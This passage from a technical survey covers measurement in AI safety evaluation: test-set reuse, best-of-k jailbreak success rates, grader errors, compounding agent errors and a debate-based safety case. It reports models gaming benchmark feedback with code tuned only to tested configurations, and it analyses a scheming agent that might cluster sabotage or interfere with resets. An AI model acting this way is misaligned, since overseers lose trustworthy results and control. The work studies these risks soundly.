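Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks with a version of the guessing strategy. They randomly assigned each prompt to one of two existing models, repeated this thousands of times, and combined the most successful assignments by majority vote. When the leaderboard published only new records in the overall score, the final combination ranked first on the reused questions in an average of 48.5% of trials. When the leaderboard published separate task scores for every combination that no earlier submission had beaten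 on every task, it did so in 95.2% of trials. The final combination never ranked first on held-out questions.

These attacks were deliberate and took up to 32,768 submissions, and the researchers leave open how often the problem arises in normal development. Hiding small improvements helps only partly. When they published results only for improvements of more than half a point, the share on one benchmark was still 66.8% with task scores, compared with 8.4% with an overall score.

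### Agents that test their own improvements

An AI agent that improves itself can easily make hundreds of comparisons on one benchmark. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called REUSE for this case. In each round the agent suggests K changes, and the evaluator compares each changed system with the current one on a fixed set of tasks. The agent learns only which change, if any, was promoted.

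Each comparison counts the tasks on which exactly one of the two systems succeeds. If the change makes no difference, the new system should win about half of those tasks, so the evaluator calculates the probability of at least as many wins in that many coin tosses. To promote the change, this probability has to be very low. In round t, after p earlier promotions, the error allowed for each comparison is

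δ = α × w × v / [C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)],

where α is the permitted error for the whole run, w = 1/[t(t + 1)] and v = 1/[(p + 1)(p + 2)]. C(t − 1, p) counts the ways to choose which earlier rounds had promotions, and K^p counts the changes that could have won them. The remaining factor of K covers the current candidates. If α is 5%, all promotions in the run are real improvements with a probability of at least 95%.

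The requirement quickly becomes strict. With eight candidates per round, there are 2,304 possible histories by the tenth round if two promotions have occurred, and each comparison can have an error probability of only about 2 × 10^-9. If half of this goes to the comparison test and half to estimating the size of the improvement, a candidate with no losses would need 30 wins, compared with five at the ordinary 5% level.

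Sun and colleagues tested REUSE with a small language model that proposed changes to a program for classifying forest types. Each run lasted 200 rounds. They called a promotion false if it brought no improvement on 50,000 separate examples. Results from 30 runs with 2,000 evaluation examples include the following.

| Rule for promotion | Promotions per run | False promotions in all runs | Final true improvement |
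|---|---|---|---|
| Best measured score | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points |
| Separate 5% test for each change | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 points |
| Bonferroni over all comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points |

Across all the rules tested, the share of false promotions reached 20.7%. But Bonferroni also had no false promotions, even though it ignores the agent's ability to adapt, so the experiment does not show that adaptation caused the errors. REUSE probably did better than Bonferroni because it uses more of its error budget early, when large improvements are easiest to find. In the first round, it allows about 50 times as much error per comparison as Bonferroni. With 10,000 evaluation examples, the gap between their final improvements almost disappeared (7.19 points against 6.90).

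False promotions also did little damage here, since choosing the best measured score led to the same final improvement as REUSE. Thirty runs without a false promotion put an upper bound of about 10% on the share of runs that have one. That is too loose to confirm the 95% guarantee, which therefore depends on the proof. The proof requires that the agent learn nothing about the evaluation tasks except the promotion decisions, so the guarantee would no longer hold if a developer read the failed examples and rewrote the agent's instructions.

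### How much harm reuse does in practice

Critics of this approach argue that worst-case theory exaggerates the danger of reusing a test set. By 2019, Recht and colleagues had published new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had reused for years, ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell by 11–14% on ImageNet and 3–15% on CIFAR-10, but the ranking of models stayed much the same, and differences between the old and new images explained most of the fall. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined more than 100 machine-learning competitions and found little evidence of severe overfitting. Blum and Hardt suggest this may be because researchers who respond only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect unknowingly following the Ladder. Sun and colleagues also cite a study of AI research agents, *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026),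 as evidence that reuse often causes less overfitting than the theory predicts.

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured how much choosing training settings on the test set raises reported accuracy. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 random combinations of settings, then chose the best combination once with a separate validation set and once with the test set. Choosing with the test set raised the reported accuracy on every benchmark, but usually by less than the normal variation between runs. On CIFAR-10 the increase was between 0.08 and 0.18 points, while the standard deviation between runs was at least 0.21. In 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs accuracy did not increase, almost always because both methods chose the same settings. The ranking of models barely changed, and the top model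 was always the same.

This is good evidence that a modest random search does little harm to comparisons of accuracy. It is weaker evidence about rare failures, where chance variation in the measured rate is large compared with the rate itself. Suppose 30 versions of a system each have a true failure rate of 0.1%, and a developer tests them all on the same 10,000 prompts. Each version should fail about ten times. If the versions fail independently, the best one will typically fail about four times, and its reported failure rate will be 0.04% instead of 0.1%. Versions of the same model tend to fail on the same prompts, which would reduce this error.

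Random search also ignores earlier results when it chooses what to try next, as Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge. Language models can read the feedback and respond to it. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 to speed up programs for graphics processors over 10 to 15 rounds. After each round, the model saw how fast its program ran in each test configuration, such as a particular problem size. Nobody told the models to exploit the test, but 16 of the 53 programs that became at least 5% faster in the tested configurations were not that much faster in a hidden one.

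In one case, Claude noticed that every tested configuration used the same value for one setting and wrote a fast path for that value alone. The program ran 8.1 times as fast as the original in the test and 10% slower in the hidden configuration. Gallego attributes nine of the 16 failures to this kind of special treatment, three to strategies that suited only the tested data, and two to code that gave wrong answers outside the tested configurations. The other two were harmless, because the hardware left no room for improvement in the hidden configuration.

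The hidden configurations were deliberately different from the tested ones, so these failures partly reflect a mismatch between test and use, which no correction for reuse can fix. But the experiment also shows how quickly detailed feedback makes a small test unreliable. Gallego applies the feedback-history bound to a ten-round search with three test configurations. To certify the final score to within a tenth of its possible range, with 95% confidence, the test would need about 530 randomly drawn configurations if the model received one yes-or-no answer per round, and about 67,000 with the detailed timings the models actually received.

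## What counts as one trial when a prompt is tried many times

All four positions use a failure rate equal to failures divided by trials, but researchers differ on what counts as a trial. Miller counts each response as one trial, while Feng and colleagues count a prompt together with all k attempts on it. The same outputs can therefore give very different failure rates. Collecting more data does not make the rates agree, because each one estimates a different quantity.

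### Three rates from the same outputs

Suppose a test has many prompts, and p_i is the elicitation probability of prompt i, the chance that one sampled response to it is a failure. The failure rate per response is the average of the p_i, which is the chance that a single response to a randomly chosen prompt fails. The failure rate per prompt is the share of prompts that meet a stated condition, such as failing more than half the time. The best-of-k rate is the share of prompts that fail at least once in k attempts. If attempts on the same prompt are independent, prompt i passes all k of them with probability (1 − p_i)^k, so the expected best-of-k rate is the average over prompts of

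1 − (1 − p_i)^k.

The three models in this table all fail on 1% of responses.

| Spread of failures | Per response | Prompts that fail more than half the time | Best-of-10 | Best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 1% of the time | 1% | 0% | 9.6% | 63% |
| One prompt in ten fails 10% of the time, the rest never | 1% | 0% | 6.5% | 10% |
| One prompt in a hundred always fails, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

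Putting the average rate of 1% into 1 − (1 − p)^100 gives 63% for all three models, which is right only for the first. A best-of-k rate counts each prompt once, so when failures are concentrated on a few prompts, most of them are repeats that add nothing. With two attempts, the size of the error is easy to work out. The chance that a prompt fails at least once is 2p_i − p_i², and averaging this over prompts gives

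[1 − (1 − p̄)²] − Var(p),

where p̄ is the average failure rate and Var(p) is the variance between prompts. The product formula is therefore too high by exactly that variance. With more attempts the error is more complicated, but it never changes direction. The true best-of-k rate always lies between p̄ and 1 − (1 − p̄)^k.

Inferring the failure rate per response from a best-of-100 rate is no more reliable. A best-of-100 rate of 63% is compatible with any failure rate per response from 1% to 63%.

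The average belongs in the formula when every attempt uses a freshly drawn prompt. Feng and colleagues point out that each attempt then has the same chance of success, which is the average over prompts. A hundred users who each send one unrelated request have a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure under any row of the table, but one user who sends the same request a hundred times has that chance only under the first row.

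Real models can be far from the first row, as Gemma 3n E4B was in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*. Qwen 2.5 7B, another small open model in that study, gave unsafe responses 7.50% of the time with five samples per prompt and 7.54% with 150. The share of prompts with at least one unsafe response rose from 13.5% to 27.3%. If every prompt had carried the average risk, those shares would have been 32% and almost 100%. The rate per response hardly changed because both runs estimated the same quantity, but the share of prompts with at least one unsafe response depends on how many times each prompt is sampled.

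Deep sampling is most useful to a developer who wants to find the prompts that can fail. In the same experiment, a model trained on the five-sample results took the prompts that had not yet failed and ranked them by predicted risk. The top tenth contained 25% of the prompts that later failed for Qwen and 19% for Gemma 3n E4B, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Testers could therefore use the ranking to find more of these prompts with the same number of extra responses, but they would overstate the failure rate for the whole test unless they corrected for the selection.

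### Goals, success criteria and conditions

Research on attacks usually reports an attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is generally the share of attack goals achieved, rather than the share of attacks that succeed, which the name suggests. A goal is typically one harmful request, and it can count as achieved whether the attack succeeded once in one attempt or once in hundreds.

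They argue that an attack success rate has no definite meaning until researchers specify three things:

- The goals are the population of harmful requests that the test prompts represent.
- The success criteria state exactly which responses count as failures of the model. A grader only approximates these criteria.
- The conditions cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints.

Researchers must also state how they combine separate attempts into one result for each goal. Two attack success rates are comparable only if these definitions match and each test measures its quantity accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues liken a mismatch to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, which would be unfair however large the trial.

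The main example Chouldechova and colleagues use is from Huang and colleagues (2023), who reported success rates on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat of 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival. The rival got one response per request. The new method got eight responses under each of 49 sampling settings, or 392 in all. A separate model scored these responses, and the method succeeded if the top-scoring one passed the grader. If each attempt on a request has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time. Readers therefore cannot tell from the gap between 89% and 31% which method works better per attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the rival 392 attempts as well.

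They then tested how much the extra attempts mattered by drawing 49 responses to each of the same 100 harmful requests under each of the 49 settings, plus two higher temperatures. For Llama 2 13B Chat, the success rate for a single attempt stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 rate rose steadily as the settings made sampling more random. More random sampling lowered the success probability of many requests but raised others slightly above zero.

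If one request in five always succeeds and the other four never do, the single-attempt rate and the best-of-49 rate are both 20%. If the first request's success probability falls to 80% and the others rise to 5% each, the single-attempt rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is 94%.

Extra attempts can make a method look better than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unchanged requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier comparison of 17 attack methods used the same requests, with about 50 attempts for each. The best method reached 88% on this model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different graders, so the figures are only roughly comparable. But a new method evaluated on its best of 50 attempts should at least beat sending the unchanged request 50 times.

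The choice of requests can also raise the rate. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that set about political activities against the OpenAI policy they were supposed to break. Only one clearly asked for something the policy prohibits, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. A model that helps with permitted requests would look unsafe on this test regardless of how many times each request was tried.

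*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ranking of two attack methods reversed when the number of responses allowed per request changed. On Vicuna, an older open model, the first method succeeded on 32% of requests with one response each, while the second succeeded on 64% with up to 25. When both were allowed up to five, the first succeeded on 66% and the second on 16%. This change also reduced the second method from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. Each figure comes from one run on 50 requests.

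### Grader errors accumulate too

A best-of-k rate gives the grader k chances to make a mistake on each prompt. Suppose a model never fails, and the grader wrongly flags 0.5% of its harmless responses. With one response per prompt, the reported failure rate is 0.5%. With 100 responses per prompt, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.995^100 = 39%,

if the grader's errors are independent. The same grader would report a rate of 0.5% or 39% for a perfectly safe model, depending on k.

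The general formula combines both kinds of grader error. If a response has a true failure probability p, the probability that the grader flags it is

q = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p),

where the true positive rate, TPR, is the share of real failures that the grader catches, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of harmless responses that it flags. Chouldechova and colleagues use the averaged version of this formula to show that overall accuracy isn't enough. In their example, a grader is 80% accurate on two systems that both fail half the time, yet it reports 60% for one system and 46% for the other because its mix of errors differs.

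If the grader flags each attempt with probability q, it flags a prompt at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. More attempts make false alarms more damaging and missed failures less so. If a prompt fails 10% of the time and the grader catches only half of its failures, the prompt still has a 99% chance of at least one correct flag in 100 attempts, assuming the misses are independent.

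False alarms may also be far from independent. A grader that misreads one style of answer will repeatedly flag the prompts that elicit it, but not others. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* reports that, for Gemma, the grader flagged only 5.1% of prompts at least once in 150 responses. If false alarms had been independent and equally common on every prompt, their rate could not have been much above 0.035%. The 39% calculation is therefore a warning about what a small error rate can do, but testers still have to measure how their own grader's mistakes are distributed.

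Nguyen and colleagues show how much the choice of grader can change a best-of-100 rate. They sent 50 unchanged harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each, at the default temperature of a common program for running open models. In their main test, with one response per request, none of the 50 had succeeded under any of three graders, but the results after 100 responses were quite different.

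| Grader | Requests with at least one success in 100 responses |
|---|---|
| Check for the absence of refusal phrases | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Language model with written scoring rules | 50% |
| Informal human review | about 42% |

The phrase check counts a response as a success if it contains none of the listed refusal phrases, even if the text is incoherent. If only one response in 20 contained none of those phrases, a request would still have a 99.4% chance of passing the check at least once in 100 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues give a similar hypothetical example, in which a 1% false positive rate makes 39.5% of requests look successful after 50 attempts.

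The 0% and 50% success rates under the language-model grader are not necessarily inconsistent. By the zero-failure bound, no successes in 50 single attempts is compatible with a success rate per response of up to 5.8%. If all requests are equally risky, a success rate of only 0.7% per response is enough to produce a best-of-100 rate of 50%. The human review suggests that many of the additional successes were real, but one person did it without formal criteria. Nguyen and colleagues had not independently validated the language-model grader, and they leave open how much of the increase comes from incoherent responses that pass the grader.

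In a larger check, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated graders with 6,642 human labels. On average, the graders did only slightly better than chance at separating harmful from harmless responses to attacks. The human reviewers saw only responses that another automated grader had flagged, so the test had unusually many difficult cases. Accuracy on ordinary responses, most of which are plain refusals, would be much higher. But a best-of-k rate depends on the responses that a grader flags, and the paper found that false alarms most inflated the scores of methods that draw many samples.

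The paper suggests collecting several flagged responses for each harmful request. In the earlier example, with a 0.5% false positive rate and 100 attempts, requiring two flags instead of one would cut the chance of a false alarm from 39% to 9%. But it would also exclude prompts that really failed only once, which would slightly change what the testers are measuring. Having people check the flagged responses avoids this problem and is affordable when flags are rare.

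*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that repeated sampling found many more failures than a single attempt, even after correcting for false positives. Most successful runs contained several harmful responses, so one grading mistake seldom decided the result.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) use the opposite rule and count an attack as successful only if all k verdicts are "harmful". If each verdict is independently "harmful" with probability q, this happens with probability q^k, so the success rate falls as k grows. In 11 combinations of attack, model and grader, going from one verdict to ten lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. With the grader's randomness switched off, the rate did not fall, so they attribute the whole drop to the grader.

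They conclude that results from a single verdict overstate the success of attacks. That is true if success means working every time, as it does for someone who wants a reliable attack. But a defender who worries about a single harmful answer needs the best-of-k rate, which a single verdict understates. Switching off the grader's randomness makes its verdicts consistent but not necessarily correct, because the grader can repeat the same mistake every time.

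### Ninety prompts, a hundred responses each

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) borrows an idea from electronics, where engineers run components under heat or vibration to make weaknesses appear sooner. Accelerated prompt stress testing samples the same prompts many times, sometimes at higher temperatures, and estimates the failure rate per response. Broadwater tested four models on 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories. At temperature zero, each model answered every prompt 100 times, giving 9,000 responses per model. A language model graded each response.

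As expected with so many more attempts, all four models failed on some prompts that had produced no failures after three responses. The grader sorted the responses into harmful content, responses that did not explicitly refuse a harmful request, incoherent text and safe responses. Broadwater then calculated the failure rate under three definitions of failure.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3n E4B | gpt-oss-20b | Ratio |
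|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content only | 5.36% | 1.26% | 4.25 |
| Harmful content or no explicit refusal | 19.50% | 1.72% | 11.37 |
| Harmful content, no explicit refusal, or incoherent text | 19.50% | 7.82% | 2.49 |

Gemma often responded to harmful requests without clearly refusing, while gpt-oss-20b produced incoherent text 6.1% of the time. Gemma fails more often under every definition, but the ratio of the two failure rates ranges from about 2.5 to more than 11. The middle category is especially debatable because many users would consider it safe to suggest a harmless alternative to a harmful request, but the grading instructions count this as a failure unless the model also refuses explicitly.

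Raising the temperature can make failures less common. The failure rate of gpt-oss-20b fell from about 8% at temperature zero to about 3% at 0.8, while the rates of the other three models stayed fairly stable.

Broadwater also reports that the two models in the table looked almost equally safe when tested with three responses per prompt, scoring 97.8% for Gemma and 98.9% for gpt-oss-20b. Broadwater presents the contrast with the 100-response results as evidence that shallow tests hide differences between models. But the three-response test gave half marks when a model did not explicitly refuse, while the 100-response test counted this as a full failure. Applying the half-mark rule to the 100-response results gives 87.6% for Gemma and 92.4% for gpt-oss-20b.

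That removes part of the gap, mainly for Gemma. Sampling each prompt more times cannot explain the rest, because 3 responses per prompt and 100 responses per prompt have the same expected average if the prompts and settings are the same. With 270 independent responses, chance would typically move the average by less than two points, but the remaining gaps are about 10 and 6.5 points, so something else probably differed between the two tests. The data support Broadwater's point that repeated sampling reveals more prompts that can fail, but they do not show that a test with few responses per prompt underestimates the failure rate per response.

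### Matching the unit to the claim

A typical user sends a request once and reads the response. The relevant figure for them is the failure rate per response, averaged over requests that resemble real use. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly argue that comparing the success rates of prompts about crime and adult content makes sense if the prompts reflect the harmful requests that users actually send in each category, because the rates then describe what happens in practice. If the test designers simply made one set of prompts harder, we can learn little about the model from the difference.

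A best-of-k rate, with k stated, measures the risk from a user who keeps resubmitting one request. The right k depends on what the developer's rate limits and monitoring allow, so a best-of-100 figure is too pessimistic for a service that blocks users after ten refusals. An average across requests can also hide the few that reliably succeed. In the third row of the first table, 99% of persistent users would never succeed, and the other 1% would succeed at the first attempt. Developers who care about the most dangerous requests therefore need a separate failure rate for each one. A user who rewrites the request after each refusal is no longer repeating the same trial, so the natural unit is the whole series of attempts.

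Multiplying the failure rate per response by the number of queries gives the expected number of failures in a deployment. Broadwater uses this method to estimate 19,504 failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma under the broadest definition, and 7,821 for gpt-oss-20b. These estimates assume that all 100,000 queries resemble the 90 test prompts, which come from a benchmark of safety risks. If only 1% of real queries did, and the others never led to failures, the estimate for Gemma would be about 195. A best-of-k rate would be wrong for this calculation because it counts a prompt that fails once the same as one that fails every time.

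Developers can serve all these readers by publishing the number of responses and failures for each prompt. With 100 responses per prompt, readers could calculate the failure rate per response and estimate the best-of-k rate for any k up to 100. Estimating the rate for larger k would require a forecast like that of Feng and colleagues. Readers could also see whether failures come from a few prompts or many, which they can't tell from a single percentage.

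## Whether small failures add up across many outputs

The expected number of failures in a deployment is easy to calculate, but the chance of serious harm is harder to work out. An AI agent on a long task changes its own situation with every action, so an error at one step can make later errors more likely. Some harms require many failures in the same run, while others can build up from answers that are individually acceptable.

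### When errors at each step can be summed

Suppose an agent takes at most L steps and its task goes wrong only if at least one step fails. The chance that the task goes wrong is then at most the sum of the chances of failure at each step (the union bound). The developer can add up upper limits on these chances if each step's limit holds no matter what happened before that step.

Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, prove this as an "adaptive cumulative-error bound". They study a model that proposes several possible next steps while imperfect checkers choose among them. Let B_t be the event that the process reaches step t and fails there, and let ε_t be a limit on the chance of that failure given the history. The proof is short:

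1. The task fails only if at least one B_t occurs, so its chance of failing is at most the sum of the probabilities P(B_t).
2. P(B_t) is the average, over all histories, of the chance of failure given the history, so it is at most the average of ε_t.
3. The chance that the task fails is therefore at most E[ε_1 + … + ε_L]. If no ε_t is ever above ε, this is at most Lε.

If each of a task's 100 steps has at most a 0.1% chance of failing, whatever happened in the earlier steps, the task fails at most 10% of the time. This holds even if the steps are not independent. Under the same condition, the product formula also gives an upper limit. After any history without a failure, the next step succeeds at least 99.9% of the time, so all 100 succeed with probability at least 0.999^100, and the task fails at most about 9.5% of the time.

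A measured failure rate does not meet this condition, because it is an average over the histories that occurred in the test. That average is good enough if deployment produces the same histories in the same proportions. Suppose an agent fails on 10% of steps when its notes contain an earlier mistake and on 0.01% of steps otherwise. If 1% of the tested steps had such notes, the measured rate is 0.11%. If longer tasks in deployment raise that share to 30%, the true rate is 3%. Kaur's warning about mismatched test prompts applies here, except that the agent's own actions create part of the mismatch.

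Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, distinguish the marginal hazard, which is averaged over histories, from the path-level hazard, which depends on the particular history. The two can differ widely. In one run they describe, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. After those early mistakes, the chance that the next turn would be useless was close to 100%, whatever the agent's average error rate.

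### How much earlier errors matter

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used human labels for each step of agent runs to measure how the error rate depends on whether the previous step was an error. A step counted as an error if the agent's decision was wrong given the evidence it had and led away from any solution. In software engineering tasks, agents made an error on 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step and on 40.4% of steps that followed an error. In computer-use tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

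If only the previous step mattered, the software agents would have a long-run error rate of about 4.8%. Using this average as an upper limit for every step would understate the error rate after an error by a factor of eight. The comparison does not prove that one error causes the next, because hard tasks produce more errors throughout. Whatever the cause, the average is too low to use for steps after an error when summing errors. Most of these errors were ordinary task mistakes, and safety failures may cluster differently.

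In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment to test whether a model's earlier errors cause later ones, apart from the difficulty of the task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. On each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's answers was wrong. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number, even if the previous total was wrong.

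Even with a perfectly correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which shows that length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected. Developers could use this method to test safety after deliberately bad histories. Such tests would match the condition in the lemma more closely than averaging over ordinary runs does, although no test can cover every history.

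The failure rate can also change before any error occurs. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Qwen3 30B, an open model, completed 75.8% of short tasks. If tasks four times as long were each equivalent to four independent short ones, the model would complete 33.0% of them, but it completed only 22.2%. For the rate to fall this low, later parts must be harder even when no error has occurred earlier, with an average success rate of about 69% per part. *Beyond pass@1* attributes the shortfall to errors that persist from step to step. But if each part kept the same failure rate, persistent errors would cluster the failures in fewer runs and leave more runs with none.

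Other models did better than the independent calculation predicts. The ten models in the study had a mean success rate of 76.3% on short tasks and 50.5% on long ones, whereas the calculation predicts only 34% (0.763^4) on long tasks. An estimate for long tasks based on the failure rate on short ones can therefore be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

### Harm that requires many bad actions

Errors that follow an earlier error in a run do not change the chance that the run contains at least one error. They matter more when harm depends on the number of errors, as it does in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025). A safety case is a developer's reasons and evidence for believing that a system will do no serious harm where it is used.

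In their scenario, an AI company has an agent do research in an offline datacentre. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a research paper, after which the company resets the datacentre. The agent might sabotage the research, for example by faking data. To prevent this, the company trains it through debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a judge decides who wins. If honest arguments win and several other assumptions hold, training limits the share of bad outputs to ε. The company continues training during deployment to keep the share within that limit.

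A low error rate is not enough if a single error could be disastrous, so Buhl and colleagues restrict the argument to a low-stakes setting, where a few bad actions can do only limited damage. They argue that effective sabotage would require at least Z bad actions, and that an agent with error rate ε cannot take that many in one run. Z comes from threat modelling, in which experts work out what the agent would have to do to succeed. To be cautious, they assume that every error has the worst result it could have.

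The expected number of bad actions is, on its own, a poor guide to the chance of reaching Z, although Buhl and colleagues consider calculating it a straightforward way to support the limit on bad actions. Suppose a run has 10,000 actions, the average error rate is 0.1%, and Z is 30. The expected number of errors is 10, well below 30, but the chance of harm depends almost entirely on how the errors cluster. The last column of the table assumes two runs a day for a year, or 730 runs, with a reset between them. The first two rows also assume that the runs are independent.

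| How errors are related within a run | Chance of at least 30 errors in a run | Chance that this happens within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.5 × 10^-7 | 0.02% |
| One run in a thousand goes wrong throughout, the rest have no errors | 10^-3 | 52% |
| Nothing assumed | Up to 1/3 | Up to 100% |

The first figure comes from the binomial distribution. In the second row, one run in a thousand has 10,000 errors, which gives the same average of 10 per run. The limit of 1/3 follows from Markov's inequality. If more than a third of runs had at least 30 errors, those runs alone would bring the average above 10. The limit is reached when a third of runs have 30 errors each and the rest have none. Even those bad runs would not look dramatic, because the agent would err on only 0.3% of its actions.

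The first figure does not require errors to be fully independent. *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics* (2018) explains that if the chance of each error stays at or below some limit whatever happened before, a high count is no more likely than it would be for independent errors with that limit as their probability. *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) proves this with a coupling, which sets the real process beside a simpler one. For example, if the limit is 0.1%, a coin that lands heads 0.1% of the time is tossed before each action. An error can occur only if the coin lands heads, and then occurs with probability q/0.001, where q is the chance of an error given the actual history. Errors still occur at the right rate, but they can never outnumber the heads, and the tosses are independent.

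The condition fails in the second row because, once a run has gone wrong, the next error is certain. Smaller violations matter too. If the limit after every history were 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the chance of at least 30 errors could be as high as 2%. The estimate of Z matters just as much. If 20 bad actions were enough for sabotage, independent errors at the original rate would reach that number 0.35% of the time.

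Testing individual actions cannot show which row applies. A developer who tested 100 complete runs would observe a million actions. If the second row applied, there would be a 90% chance that all 100 runs were clean. If the developer then treated the actions as independent, the rule of three would put the error rate below 0.0003%, although the true average would be more than 300 times as high. The developer should instead count each run as one trial, and would need about 3,000 clean runs to show with 95% confidence that no more than one run in a thousand goes wrong.

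Continued training could cut short a streak of errors if the debates detected them. However, the safety case mainly addresses a scheming agent that misbehaves only where the debates fail to catch it, and such an agent would have every reason to concentrate its errors in one run. The calculation proposed by Buhl and colleagues can account for this if it assigns some probability to a very high error rate, but debate training by itself limits only the average error rate.

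The argument also requires that separate runs don't coordinate. If the agent could carry a plan from one run to the next, 10 errors per run would add up to 30 after about three runs, or a day and a half. Resetting the datacentre is meant to prevent this, but Buhl and colleagues note that the agent might interfere with the reset. Copies of the same model might also make matching choices without communicating, because they reason in the same way. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques.

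### Harm from individually acceptable answers

A count of errors also misses harm from outputs that contain none. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that their checks might pass a paper whose statements are true but subtly misleading, and that individually harmless flaws could do damage together. Answers to questions can combine in the same way. Suppose a company allows a chatbot to give the average salary of any group of at least nine people. A team of ten earns an average of $50,000, and without one member, the average is $49,000. Both answers are permitted, so a grader who checks them one at a time would record a failure rate of zero, but together they reveal that the excluded member earns $59,000.

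Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, therefore measure what a person learns from all the answers together. They start with a forbidden question and the set of answers to it that the person should not learn. Let p(a) be the person's belief in a forbidden answer a beforehand, and p(a | h) the belief after reading a set of responses h. The leakage is

Σ p(a | h) × log[p(a | h)/p(a)],

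where the sum runs over the forbidden answers. With natural logarithms, moving from 10% to 90% confidence in a single forbidden answer leaks 1.98, while moving from 0.1% to 0.9% leaks only 0.02. Both changes multiply the belief by nine, but the second leaves the person almost as unsure as before. Becoming confident in a harmless answer adds nothing to the sum. Because responses vary, Glukhov and colleagues average the leakage over the responses that the model might give.

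They then ask what happens when a safety mechanism limits the expected leakage of each answer to ε. Their theorem puts the total for k answers at no more than

kε + D,

where D measures how strongly each response depends on the earlier ones, given which answer to the forbidden question is true. D is zero if that answer fully determines the responses, or if the responses are independent once it is fixed.

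D can be much larger than kε. In the salary example, each average reveals little about one person when the other salaries are unknown. But once that person's salary is fixed, either average determines the other, so nearly all the leakage comes from D. A developer who checks each answer separately would estimate only kε and miss most of the leakage.

The theorem also covers only queries fixed in advance. Glukhov and colleagues assume that a person can ask questions in separate conversations, so the mechanism cannot take earlier answers into account. But the proof does not cover a person who uses those answers to choose another question, as a real user could.

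Even for fixed queries, the proof has a gap. Its last step treats a sum over the forbidden answers as if it covered all answers, but this partial sum can be negative. Suppose someone is 90% sure of the forbidden answer, and each response independently has a 50% chance of containing a sign of that answer if it is true and no chance if it is false. D is then zero. One response leaks 0.0045 on average, but two leak 0.0121, more than twice as much. The bound is correct for mutual information, the standard measure of what one quantity reveals about another, because that measure also counts the harmless answers.

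### Why privacy guarantees add up

Glukhov and colleagues compare today's output filters to early attempts to protect privacy by removing names from datasets. Those attempts failed because details that were harmless on their own could still identify someone when combined. Researchers designed differential privacy for this kind of problem.

An ε-private answer to a salary question would include fresh random noise, so that changing one salary changes the probability of the next answer by a factor of at most e^ε. This limit holds whatever answers the person asking has already seen, as the cumulative-error lemma requires, so they can choose each question after reading the previous answers. Over k answers, the factors multiply to at most e^(kε), so the privacy losses add up to at most kε, with no dependence term.

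The classic composition theorems require the designer to set each answer's ε in advance. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) relaxes this requirement. A privacy filter stops answering before the total exceeds a preset limit, while a privacy odometer keeps a running total without a preset limit. The paper shows that filters can nearly match the ordinary theorems but that odometers must sometimes give a slightly weaker bound. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) later constructed filters that essentially match advanced composition, even when earlier results influence each new ε.

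Measured failure rates do not compose in this way. In differential privacy, the designer chooses the noise and can prove that the limit holds for every dataset, question and history. A tester who measures a failure rate of 0.1% has an average over the tested histories and no proof about the others. More trials make that average more precise but do not prove a limit that holds after every history. Similarly, the leakage limit of Glukhov and colleagues does not compose, because it applies only to what the person believed at the start. If it also held for everything the person could believe after earlier answers, the expected leaks would add up to at most kε, even for adaptively chosen questions.

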